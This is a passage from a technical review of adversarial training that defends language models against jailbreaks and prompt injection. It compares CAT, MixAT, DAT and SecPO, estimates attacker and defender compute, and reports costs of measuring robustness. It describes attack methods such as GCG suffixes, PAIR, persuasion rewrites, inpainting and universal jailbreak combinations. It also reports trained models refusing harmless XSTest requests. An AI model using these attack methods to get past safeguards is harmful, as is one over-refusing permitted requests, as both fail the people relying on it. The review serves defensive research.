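$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{PAP-AT}}=\mathcal{R}(x),\qquad \mathcal{S}_{\text{DualAT}}=\mathcal{R}(x)\cup\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon),\qquad \mathcal{S}_{\text{MixAT}}=\bigcup_{x'\in\mathcal{R}(x)\cup\{x\}}\mathcal{B}(x',\epsilon).$$

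Rewriting a request moves the centre of CAT's small perturbation ball much further than ten gradient steps could, and the gradient steps then search around the new centre. MixAT compares text embeddings of several attacks on one request and reports that the perturbed rewrite was the least similar to the original. This illustrates the idea, but one request is weak evidence for it.

Rewriting adds less than a dollar in API fees per run. The table gives training times for Zephyr 7B on two A100s.

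| Method | Weight updates | A100-hours | A100-seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 760 | 13.3 | 63 |
| PAP-AT | 300 | 5.7 | 68 |
| MixAT | 300 | 8.0 | 96 |

MixAT's run is shorter than CAT's only because it makes fewer updates. Each MixAT update takes about 50% longer than a CAT update, probably because the rewrites are longer than the plain requests. PAP-AT, which has no continuous attack, takes 29% less time than MixAT.

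### What each part contributes

The last column of this table shows how many harmless requests the model answered, out of the 250 in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal. The other columns show attack success rates on Zephyr 7B.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | Any of seven | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
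| R2D2 | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 45% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| PAP-AT | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% | 74.0% |

PAP-AT and R2D2 have the same at-least-one ASR but are vulnerable to different attacks. PAP-AT's training on rewrites stopped PAP but left the model open to GCG, while R2D2's training on GCG suffixes left it open to PAP. Training on either kind of text attack alone protected the model mainly against similar attacks.

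DualAT and MixAT differ by three requests out of 40, too few to settle which is better. A sweep over the share of rewrites gives more convincing evidence: MixAT had the lower at-least-one ASR at eight of the nine shares between 10% and 90%, and averaged 14% across them, compared with 38% for DualAT. Perturbing the rewrites themselves therefore seems to help.

The same sweep shows that a defender needs few rewrites. Without any, the run is a CAT run shortened to MixAT's length, and its final at-least-one ASR was 75%. Using rewrites 10% of the time lowered this to 22.5%. Larger shares gave between 5% and 20%, with no clear trend.

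#### The cost in refusals

MixAT also reduced the at-least-one ASR on five other models, but usually at some cost to helpfulness.

| Model | Any attack, CAT | Any attack, MixAT | Harmless answered, CAT | Harmless answered, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 70% | 15% | 50.8% | 74.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 52.5% | 68.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.5% | 25% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.5% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 59.2% |
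| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.5% | 15% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.5% | 7.5% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

Before adversarial training, all six models answered at least 94% of the harmless requests. Four of them refused more of these requests after MixAT than after CAT, so part of MixAT's robustness on those four may come from refusing more in general. Llama 3 8B also lost conversational ability, as its MT-Bench score fell from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100 after MixAT, compared with 65.7 after CAT. A version of Llama 3 8B released by LAT's developers was easier to break than MixAT's, with an at-least-one ASR of 40%, but it answered 63.6% of the harmless requests and scored 67.3 on MT-Bench.

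Rewriting every harmful request may avoid much of this over-refusal. With $\alpha=1$, Zephyr answered 93.6% of the harmless requests, nearly as many as after PAP-AT, and its at-least-one ASR was 12.5%. XSTest's harmless requests are short and direct, like plain harmful ones, so a model that learns to refuse everything close to a plain harmful request may start refusing them too. But the 93.6% comes from a single run, and three runs at the default setting with different random seeds gave 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%. The model trained only on rewrites also complied with three of the 40 plain harmful requests.

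#### How far to trust 40 requests

If no attack succeeds on 40 requests, the true attack success rate could still be about 7%. When MixAT extended the test to 240 requests and left out GCG, the at-least-one ASR from the remaining attacks rose from 0% to 6.7%. Running GCG on all 240 would have taken six days on an A100 for each model, so MixAT's results against GCG still come from the original 40 requests.

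The paper also gives two figures for MixAT on Zephyr, 12.5% in the text and 15% in the main results. The repeated evaluations suggest that the difference comes from the human-written jailbreaks. These evaluations leave those jailbreaks out and give 12.5% on the first set of attacks. Counting them would add one more broken request.

### One GCG prompt in ten

GCG was the most effective attack against MixAT on Zephyr, so MixAT's developers trained a version in which 10% of the harmful prompts carried GCG suffixes, with the usual perturbation added to the embeddings. The rest were split equally between rewrites and plain requests. Each GCG search ran for 100 steps, a fifth of the standard length.

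| Model | Training time, without → with GCG | GCG's success rate | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, one H200 | 2h05 → 16h00 | 12.5% → 2.5% | 15% → 7.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, one H200 | 1h40 → 12h50 | 22.5% → 2.5% | 25% → 15% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, two H200s | 3h00 → 24h15 | 5% → 2.5% | 15% → 5% |

These times are a roughly eightfold increase. The paper gives the factor as eight in one place and five in another, but only eight matches its measurements. On Zephyr, running the attack search on a tenth of the harmful prompts took 87% of the run time.

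The number of search steps explains the extra training time. If MixAT kept CAT's eight harmful requests per batch, its 300 updates included about 240 GCG prompts, which needed 24,000 search steps, more than the 20,000 in R2D2's published settings. The extra 13 hours and 55 minutes works out to 2.1 seconds per step, a plausible speed for this hardware. MixAT starts every search from scratch, so a persistent pool like R2D2's might reduce the compute needed.

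On Zephyr, adding GCG prompts raised the estimated cost of training from about \$11 to \$80, and the model resisted attacks on three more requests out of 40. Changing the share of rewrites worked as well at no extra cost. Without any GCG prompts, runs with 60% and 90% rewrites reached at-least-one ASRs of 5% and 7.5%. The case for training on GCG prompts is stronger on Llama 3 8B, where the number of requests on which GCG attacks succeeded fell from nine to one, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

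### Attacks computed once

MixAT also tests generating all the adversarial examples on the original model before training and never updating them. The at-least-one ASR roughly doubled. In the paper's text, it rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B, while the detailed results give 15% to 25% and 25% to 55%.

It is less clear which part of the static attacks became outdated. PAP never queries the model being trained, so its rewrites are no better suited to the original weights than to later ones, but the continuous perturbations depend on the weights. The experiment therefore probably measures the benefit of recomputing the perturbations, and provides little evidence about how often a defender should refresh the text. The results for GCG are also mixed. Its success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 22.5% to 40% when the attacks were static, but it fell slightly on Zephyr.

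Even the static version did far better than CAT, which had at-least-one ASRs of 70% and 82.5% on these two models. On Llama 3 8B, the static version also answered more harmless requests than ordinary MixAT (56% compared with 40%), so part of its extra vulnerability may come from refusing less.

### Prompts from a diffusion model

PAP can only produce the kinds of rewording in its list of techniques. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that adversarial training has two sources of error. The inner search may miss the worst change to a given prompt, and the training prompts may cover too little of what people could write. Most research has addressed the first. They blame the second for failures such as a model resisting an optimised suffix but complying when someone puts the request in the past tense.

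Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates prompts with a diffusion language model. Such a model fills in masked tokens anywhere in a text, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. DAT can therefore fix the opening of a harmful reply and have the model fill in a prompt that might have come before it. It works as follows:

1. For each of 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, the eight-billion-parameter diffusion model LLaDA writes 1,000 prompts.
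2. The model to be defended answers every prompt, and a judge model scores the answers for harmfulness.
3. DAT keeps the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, or 1,600 in total.
4. A modified version of CAT trains the model on these prompts, with 20 attack steps per update on Llama 3 8B and no practical limit on the size of the perturbation.

#### What generation costs

Hu and colleagues do not report how long it took to write and filter 100,000 prompts, but a rough estimate is possible. A diffusion model usually processes the whole text on every pass. If it makes 64 passes over 128 tokens, each prompt takes

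$$2\times 8\times10^{9}\times128\times64\approx1.3\times10^{14}\ \text{FLOPs}.$$

All 100,000 would then take about $1.3\times10^{19}$, the compute of 80 standard GCG searches. The target model's answers add about 3% if they average 256 tokens. Since DAT discards more than 98% of what it generates, each prompt it keeps takes as much compute as about 25 GCG steps.

On these assumptions, generating the prompts takes more than ten times as much compute as the training run that uses them. However, the defender needs to generate them only once. Since LLaDA's prompts do not depend on the target model, a second model would need only a new round of filtering.

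The filtering is worth the compute it takes. In a separate experiment, training on the 16 best prompts per behaviour gave 78% robustness against new diffusion-written prompts, while training on the 16 worst gave 39%. A single well-chosen prompt per behaviour gave 46%. Increasing the number of good prompts from one to 16 did not visibly change how many harmless requests the model answered.

#### Results against MixAT

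Hu and colleagues tested on 100 harmful requests from a different collection, JailbreakBench. Their attacks included Best-of-N jailbreaking and Inpainting, a diffusion attack that generates prompts by the same method that produced DAT's training data. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, 1,000 tries | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
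| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts alone | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from the Inpainting attack. The other four attacks together broke MixAT on at most 10% of requests (the sum of their separate success rates) and DAT on between 8% and 18%, so on those attacks DAT is no better than MixAT and may be worse. The pattern is the same on Qwen2.5 14B, where the at-least-one ASR is 18% for DAT and 75% for MixAT, but the two differ little outside Inpainting.

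This favors DAT, which had trained on prompts from the attack that decides the result. The result still counts against MixAT, because inpainting produces ordinary text that anyone could submit, and its prompts transfer well between models. The Llama 3 model trained with MixAT and GCG had an at-least-one ASR of 15% in its developers' own test, and one attack from outside that test raised it to 77%.

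Training on diffusion prompts without continuous perturbations left the model vulnerable to Best-of-N, much as PAP-AT left Zephyr vulnerable to GCG. The two methods write prompts quite differently, but in both cases combining text and continuous attacks protected the model better than using either alone. Llama 3 8B models trained with DAT, CAT and MixAT answered almost the same share of harmless requests, between 45% and 47%. The model without adversarial training answered 66% in this version of the test, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the MixAT paper.

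Hu and colleagues support their method with a theorem. Suppose that the loss under attack never exceeds $M$ in size, and that the diffusion model's prompts differ from the prompts people would really write by an average total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{diffusion}}|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where the two terms are the average losses under attack on the two sets of prompts. Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1, and the difference could never exceed $2M$ anyway, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is small. Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$ for LLaDA. The theorem also describes unfiltered samples, whereas DAT trains on the most harmful 1.6%.

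### Later methods that search in text

Some later methods keep the attack in text throughout and make it practical by generating many prompts at once. An early example is Self-RedTeam, in which one model both writes attacks and answers them. Liu and colleagues found that this self-play took 44–48% longer than the same reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks, in line with its use of 50% more training samples. When both runs also included ordinary fine-tuning, adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded against Qwen2.5 14B 37% of the time after self-play and 51% of the time after training on fixed attacks. The two runs did not differ on the DAN jailbreaks.

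Liu and colleagues also compared Self-RedTeam with LAT. LAT stopped nearly all harmful replies, but the share of XSTest's harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, compared with 94.8% after Self-RedTeam's self-play. This drop probably reflects poor tuning as well as the method, since LAT models answered far more harmless requests in other studies. MixAT's developers also reported that LAT was hard to tune, because small gains in robustness came with steep losses in helpfulness.

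*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger text search during training. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other document that a model reads while working for someone else. The researchers first tried continuous perturbations, adding ten adjustable vectors to each injected text and optimising them for five or ten steps. Injections then succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text, and one version's score on a knowledge test fell by almost half. This is limited evidence against continuous methods, because the injection test used only simple attacks, which training on fixed text already handled well.

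The main method uses PAIR to search for the strongest injection for each of 19,157 training examples, with 240 tries per example against the current model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the run took 18 hours on 16 H200s, which is 288 GPU-hours, or 54 GPU-seconds per example including weight updates. One standard GCG search takes about 11 minutes on an H100. The PAIR search is this fast because the model is updated only about 75 times, on 256 examples each time, so 256 examples can be searched at once. These totals exclude the attacking model and the judge, which ran on Google's servers and together handled about nine million calls.

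Chen and colleagues then reused the finished injections to train the larger Qwen3.6 27B, which took 56 GPU-hours and no new search. The table shows how often a genetic search not used in training succeeded within 800 tries. DPO is a standard loss for preference training, and SecPO is Chen and colleagues' replacement for it.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections, DPO loss | 89.1% | 93.7% |
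| Searched injections, DPO loss | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Searched injections, SecPO loss | 12.3% | 13.3% |

With the DPO loss, the searched injections helped Llama, the model they targeted, about twice as much as they helped Qwen. Staleness may explain the difference, though the two models also differ in size and training. Switching to the SecPO loss nearly closed the gap without extra search. DPO penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour on the injected text, which is the behaviour the defender wants to remove. SecPO compares the model's behaviour with the original model's behaviour on the same text without the injection. The comparison does not include a model trained with SecPO on fixed injections, so it does not show how much of the search a better loss could have replaced.

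Neither model lost measurable ability on six standard benchmarks. Ability is easier to preserve when training against prompt injection, because the right response is to carry on with the user's task. The model never has to learn to refuse, so it is less likely to start refusing harmless requests.

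## Attacker compute against defender compute

All the methods above reduce the compute a defender uses. How much protection this compute provides depends on how much compute an attacker then needs to break the model.

### Defining the ratio

Let $D$ be the compute spent on adversarial training, inner searches and outer updates together. Let $A_\tau$ be the compute an attacker needs per request to reach a success rate of $\tau$ against the trained model. The attacker-to-defender compute ratio is

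$$Q_\tau=\frac{A_\tau}{D}.$$

$Q_\tau$ is meaningful only for a named attack, success rate and unit. R2D2 took 128 A100-hours to train. A standard GCG search takes 20 minutes on an A100 and succeeds on about 6% of requests, so $Q_{6\%}$ is about 1/384 in GPU time.

The search share concerns only how $D$ divides between search and updates, so it doesn't depend on the attacker at all. A training run could have a search share of 99% and still produce a model that the first jailbreak breaks. The two quantities are connected when a defender makes the search cheaper. If the search share is $\sigma$, the search now takes $1/f$ of its former compute, and the model stays equally hard to break, then the ratio rises by a factor of

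$$\frac{1}{(1-\sigma)+\sigma/f}.$$

Cutting the search's compute to a tenth raises the ratio 9.2 times when the search makes up 99% of training compute, but only 1.9 times when it makes up 53%, its share of the passes in a CAT run. Reducing search compute further therefore helps much less once a defender has switched to continuous perturbations.

A model without adversarial training also takes some compute to attack, so the benefit of training is the rise in $A_\tau$ over that baseline. A high ratio may simply mean that the attack is inefficient.

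### One training run against many attempts

A defender trains the model once, and that training protects it in every later conversation. After 384 attempts, about 23 of them successful, attackers who each run their own GCG search against R2D2 will together have used as much compute as its developers did. A widely used model will probably face far more attempts than that.

Other differences favour the attacker. The defender has to cover every harmful request someone might make, including those missing from the training set, whereas an attacker may need only one success on one request. An attacker can also search for much longer than the defender did, about ten times as long per prompt for R2D2. If a finished prompt works on $m$ requests, the compute per request falls to $A_\tau/m$, and anyone who copies the prompt needs almost no compute.

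In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding such reusable attacks. In July 2026 they ran 1,000 random combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques against four commercial models. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of \$58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of \$278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one for either model this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than \$14,000.

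These prices assume that the attacker already has the researchers' software, and the tests left out attacks like GCG that adapt to the target. The prices can't be converted into attacker-to-defender ratios, because the estimate does not cover what the developers spent, and a developer may use filters and monitors as well as training. They do show how unevenly the models are protected. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so a developer's spending protects only its own model.

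### Limiting the attacker by compute

Jain and colleagues argued that limiting how much an attacker can change the input, as threat models for images do, makes little sense for language models. Nobody inspects a prompt before the model reads it, so an attacker gains little by making the change invisible, and the limit on input length is too high to matter. They proposed limiting the number of model evaluations instead. Their tests used 513,000 evaluations, the same number as their reference attack, and set no limit on suffix length.

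There are two reasons to limit the attacker's compute. Real attackers have limited compute, so a defence that greatly raises the compute they need is useful even if it can't stop every attack. Researchers also can't simulate an attacker with unlimited compute. A compute limit indirectly restrains suffix length too, because a longer suffix enlarges the search space without increasing the number of candidates the attacker can test.

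#### When the search gets cheaper

A fixed number of evaluations achieves more as search algorithms improve. Faster-GCG matched plain GCG using an eighth of the evaluations, so a model that withstands 200,000 evaluations of plain GCG might fail against Faster-GCG well within that limit. One wide BEAST search takes about 9,400 passes, so about 55 of them would fit in the budget of 513,000.

Jain and colleagues predicted that much better text optimisers would return language-model security to a state more like that of computer vision. They left open whether anyone could prove a minimum compute budget for breaking a given defence. Without such a proof, a claim that a defence holds up to some compute limit covers only the attacks known at the time.

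#### When the attacker changes method

Counting only evaluations of the target model misses most of the compute used by attacks that run mainly on other models. In PAIR, a separate model writes the prompts, and a 20-step run needs only 20 replies from the target. Even if every token of a 256-token reply counts as an evaluation, that is 1% of the budget. PAIR nevertheless succeeded on 47.8% of requests against R2D2, compared with about 6% for GCG. Counting FLOPs across all the models involved would include the rest of PAIR's compute, but PAIR would still need far less than GCG.

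The relevant quantity is therefore a minimum over attacks,

$$A_\tau=\min_g A_{\tau,g},$$

where $A_{\tau,g}$ is the compute that attack $g$ needs. An evaluator can only try some of the possible attacks, so any measured $A_\tau$ is an upper limit on what a well-chosen attack needs. Adversarial training against one attack can raise that attack's term a long way without moving the minimum.

Attackers can also replace compute with expertise and working time, which a FLOP limit does not restrict. Timm and colleagues had one experienced red-teamer assemble 500 combinations from the same techniques. The share that were universal rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that breaking safeguards against biological misuse took five hours of work, compared with ten minutes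 for other harmful content.

If the attacker has the weights, the limit may not matter. Jain and colleagues noted that such an attacker could remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, without needing an adversarial prompt. They recommended testing defences mainly against attackers who can't see the weights.

### Scaling both sides

Howe and colleagues measured attack and defence compute on the same models. Most of their experiments used classifiers, which they made by replacing a language model's output layer and fine-tuning the model on 20,000 examples. Four of the six tasks were spotting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, and choosing the more harmless of two. The other two tasks were artificial. In PasswordMatch, the classifier checked whether two strings matched, and in WordLength, it judged which of two words was longer. An attack succeeded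 if it changed a correct classification to an incorrect one.

The models were ten Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest Pythia model to under 20% on the largest. On spam, GCG succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million.

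Attack compute had a steadier effect. If $p$ is the success rate and $A$ the compute per example, the results roughly followed

$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}=a\log_{10}A+b,$$

so doubling the compute multiplies the odds of success by $2^a$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task.

#### The training loop

Each round of adversarial training had four steps:

1. GCG attacked 200 training examples, using the current model, and the results joined a pool that was never emptied.
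2. The loop drew up to 800 attacked examples from the pool and filled the batch up to 1,000 with clean ones.
3. The model trained on this batch.
4. The loop saved a copy of the model for later testing.

After the fourth round, the pool held more than 800 attacks, and the loop favoured those that were recent or still produced a high loss. It gradually stopped using old prompts, whereas R2D2 improves them.

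The number of GCG steps per example rose from 8 in the first rounds to 64 in the last, because an attack of fixed strength almost stopped working against later versions of the model. Larger models trained for fewer rounds to keep compute similar across sizes: 60 rounds for the smallest model, 8 for models with a billion parameters, and 5 for the largest.

Five rounds of adversarial training cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% on models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more FLOPs.

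#### How the compute was counted

Howe and colleagues recorded every forward and backward pass in the search and the weight updates, converted them to FLOPs at the usual rates, and divided the total by the compute for pretraining the same model. Each Pythia model was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, which takes $1.8\times10^{12}N$ FLOPs for $N$ parameters. A given number of GCG steps therefore uses the same fraction of pretraining compute at every model size. They calculated the attacker's compute per input by dividing the search compute for the whole test set by the number of examples.

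#### Who gains when both sides spend more

For each model size they plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the defence compute. On logarithmic axes the relation was close to a line,

$$\log A_{2\%}=s\log D+c,$$

with a slope $s$ below 1 for every size. Doubling $D$ therefore multiplies $A_{2\%}$ by $2^s$, which is less than two. If $s$ were one half, for example, the defender would have to quadruple the compute to make the attacker double theirs. When both sides double their compute on a model of fixed size, the attack succeeds more often. The ratio $A_{2\%}/D$ also falls as $D$ grows, in proportion to $D^{s-1}$.

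This was less favourable to defenders than an earlier analysis. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on the same project, reported that the attacker's compute rose in proportion to the defender's, which would be a slope of 1. Even at that slope, Gleave thought defence required orders of magnitude too much compute. In the plot by Howe and colleagues for spam, defence compute ranges from roughly 0.01% to 1% of pretraining compute, while attacking one email takes between a hundred-millionth and a millionth of it. The defender uses very roughly 10,000 times as much compute as an attack on one email. At a 2% success rate, the attacker needs about 50 emails per success, so the defender's compute would be enough for about 200 successes.

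For larger models, the lines lie higher and further to the left, so adversarial training with the same fraction of pretraining compute gives more resistance to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, a sufficiently large model could take more compute to attack than to defend.

#### A worked example

The 2.6-billion-parameter Pythia model shows the sizes involved. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the spam data for eight Pythia models and asked how much defence compute brought GCG's success rate down to 10%. The training run for this model had five rounds of 200 attacked emails. With searches rising from 8 to 64 steps, the average is 36, so the run contained

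$$5\times200\times36=36{,}000\ \text{GCG steps}.$$

The test attack used 128 steps per email. Both sides attacked the same model with the same suffix length and number of candidates, so steps are a fair unit. Leaving out the weight updates, which add little, the ratio is

$$\frac{128}{36{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{281}.$$

Pretraining took about $4.7\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, and Canale estimates that the defence took about 0.03% of that, or $1.4\times10^{18}$. On these figures, one attack takes about $5\times10^{15}$ FLOPs, a millionth of pretraining, which matches the top of the range that Howe and colleagues plotted.

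With a success rate of at most 10%, the attacker needs at least ten attempts per success. An attacker with the same compute as the defender would therefore get no more than 28 successes. Someone who wants a single spam email to get through needs far less compute than the defender used. Thousands of separate searches would take far more, provided that attackers can't reuse each other's suffixes.

#### How far size could carry the defender

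Canale found that the defence compute needed for the 10% target grew as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. It fell from about 0.3% of pretraining at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest. An attack with a fixed number of steps grows in proportion to $N$, so the ratio grows as $N^{0.40}$. Starting from 1/281, it would reach 1 after a further increase in size of

$$281^{1/0.40}\approx1.3\ \text{million times},$$

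or at around three quadrillion parameters. The most favourable exponent in the interval still gives about 40 trillion. Nobody should read a forecast into an extrapolation that long, but it suggests that model size alone will not soon make one attack as expensive as the defence.

The interval doesn't cover another source of uncertainty in the exponent. Larger models trained for fewer rounds, so the searches against them reached full strength sooner. Some of the larger models' apparent efficiency may come from training against strong attacks early.

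#### What classifiers leave out

Classifiers made it possible to compare models across three orders of magnitude in size, because even the smallest models could do most of the tasks and attack success could be measured without a judge. Classifiers are also used as content filters. But an attack on a classifier only has to flip a binary label, while a jailbreak has to elicit a whole harmful reply, so the relation between attack steps and success may be different for chat models.

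During adversarial training, the classifiers kept or improved their accuracy on clean examples, but many chat models in earlier experiments began refusing harmless requests. A compute ratio for chat models would therefore have to compare defences with the same rate of these refusals.

The tests also used the attack that the models had trained on. When the adversarial tokens went inside the text instead of at the end, each doubling of defence compute helped the defender even less. Howe and colleagues suggest that training on internal vectors might move the balance towards the defender, because it uses compute more efficiently than GCG. The 36-fold reduction in GPU-hours on Llama 2 would raise the ratio of attacker to defender compute 36-fold if the attacker's task stayed equally hard.

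### Plotting attack success against FLOPs

*Risk Under Pressure* measures the compute used to attack chat models, but not the compute used to defend them. It borrows from computer security the idea of a work factor, which is the effort needed to break a system. After each attack step, a judge model checks the target's reply, and the attack stops at the first success. For each step, the paper counts the compute for generating and judging the reply, as in its formula for PAIR, plus any search. JailBroken picks one of eight fixed templates at random, such as a role-play or an encoding, so it adds no search compute. GCG's search adds the equivalent of 131 forward passes through the target per step.

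The paper plots the share of requests broken against the average FLOPs per request, for each limit of up to ten steps. For four models on 200 HarmBench requests, the table lists the compute at which the attack has broken half of the requests, in trillions of FLOPs, and the success rate after ten steps.

| Model | Templates, ASR | Templates, compute to 50% | PAIR, ASR | PAIR, compute to 50% | GCG, ASR | GCG, compute to 50% |
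|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, SafeRL | 83% | 24.5 | 75% | 44.8 | 67% | 189 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% | 21.2 | 98% | 31.3 | 36% | not reached |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 90% | 25.7 | 79% | 72.4 | 54% | 504 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 22.8 | 97% | 38.9 | 73% | 400 |

#### How the rankings change

Against templates, Qwen3 4B has the second-lowest attack success rate but takes the least compute to break, while Tulu 3 has the third-lowest rate and takes the most compute. Ranking the models by compute instead of success rate also swaps Tulu 3 and the SafeRL model against PAIR, and it moves the SafeRL model below Qwen2.5 7B against GCG.

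Every one of these changes favours a larger model over a smaller one, partly because each pass through a larger model takes more FLOPs whether or not the model resists better. In the paper, GCG needed 20 times as much compute to break half the requests on Qwen2.5 7B as on the half-billion-parameter version. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, which leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for greater resistance. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing attack compute by pretraining compute. Attackers who run the model themselves need the extra compute, but on a hosted service the developer runs the model and the attacker pays by the token.

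The curves are more informative when the models have the same size. Under PAIR, the curves for Qwen3 4B and its SafeRL version cross, with the original model harder to break at very little compute and the SafeRL version harder to break at more. Under template attacks, the two success rates are nearly equal after ten steps, but the SafeRL curve is lower throughout, so its training delayed the attacks. A single success rate at a fixed number of steps would not show the crossing or the delay.

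Averages over requests also hide differences between types of harm. The compute needed to break the SafeRL model with templates varied about fivefold, with harassment taking the most and cybercrime the least. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, the attacker had more success per FLOP against the SafeRL version than against the original model.

#### What ten steps can show

On Qwen2.5 7B, a GCG step takes about 200 trillion FLOPs by the paper's formula, so GCG broke half the requests after an average of about two steps. Two steps can replace only a few of the suffix's 20 tokens, so much of this success may come from requests that the model would have answered with little or no search. For Qwen3 4B, "not reached" means not reached within ten steps, while a standard search runs for 500.

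The paper also reports an average efficiency, defined as the area under the curve divided by the largest compute budget. This definition gives an average success rate, which has no unit, but the published values are in success per trillion FLOPs, so the calculation apparently divides by compute a second time. The values can still be used to compare models under the same attack.

A further experiment tested whether attackers can run the search on a model other than the target. Suffixes that GCG had optimised on another open model broke Qwen3 8B on 15% of requests, and extra steps soon stopped helping. The results section gives the source of the suffixes as the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but the setup description gives it as an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3. Each step took about a sixteenth of the compute of attacking the target directly if the source was Qwen2.5, but no less compute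 if it was Tulu 3.

None of the three attacks adapted to a particular defence, which *Risk Under Pressure* acknowledges would probably lower the compute needed.

### The cost of measuring robustness

A defender has to run the attacks to measure $A_\tau$, and this can take more compute than training. In the scaling experiments, testing one checkpoint of a classifier took 128 GCG steps on each of 500 examples, or 64,000 steps in total, compared with about 36,000 in the whole adversarial training run of the 2.6-billion-parameter model.

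Testing a chat model against attacks can also take more compute than adversarial training. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) combined six attacks, including GCG, BEAST, PAIR and human-written jailbreaks. They tried 727 prompts for every harmful request and counted the request as broken if any prompt worked. This took 1,731 seconds per request on an H100, or 144 H100-hours per model for their 300 requests. R2D2's training took 128 A100-hours, and A100s are slower than H100s.

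They then tested whether three quicker measurements could predict the result: the success rate of the plain request, a measurement from prefilling the start of the reply, and another from a gradient attack on the embeddings.

| Measurement | Time per request | Share of the full set's time |
|---|---|---|
| All six attacks | 1,731 s | 1 |
| Embedding attack | about 5 s | 1/350 |
| Plain request or prefilled reply | about 1 s | 1/1,700 |

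Across 33 open models, the proxies predicted the results of the combined attacks well, with a best linear correlation of 0.87 and a best rank correlation of 0.94. The published abstract by Beyer and colleagues gives 0.86 and 0.97. Plain requests ranked models best across model families. With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding attack ranked models better, because a robust model may refuse every plain request in such a small set.

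Ranking models well does not show their level of risk. Most models complied with under 5% of plain requests, including many that the combined attacks broke far more often. The ranking may also be wrong for a model trained on the proxy itself. Ordinary refusal training lowers compliance with plain requests, and CAT trains against an embedding attack, so a model could improve on either measurement without improving as much against other attacks. The 33 models included some trained with CAT and similar methods, which is reassuring, but too few to establish whether the ranking holds for such models.

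Beyer and colleagues also saved copies of Llama 3 8B at different points in robustness training and found that they could use the proxies to identify which copies resisted attacks best. This is useful to a defender who has many copies to compare but has enough compute to run the full set of attacks on only one.

Screening attacks instead of models also saves compute. Timm and colleagues ran their 1,500 combinations on 40 requests and kept only those that worked on at least half the requests in a domain. Running all 1,500 on the full set of 360 requests would have taken nine times as many trials as that first stage.
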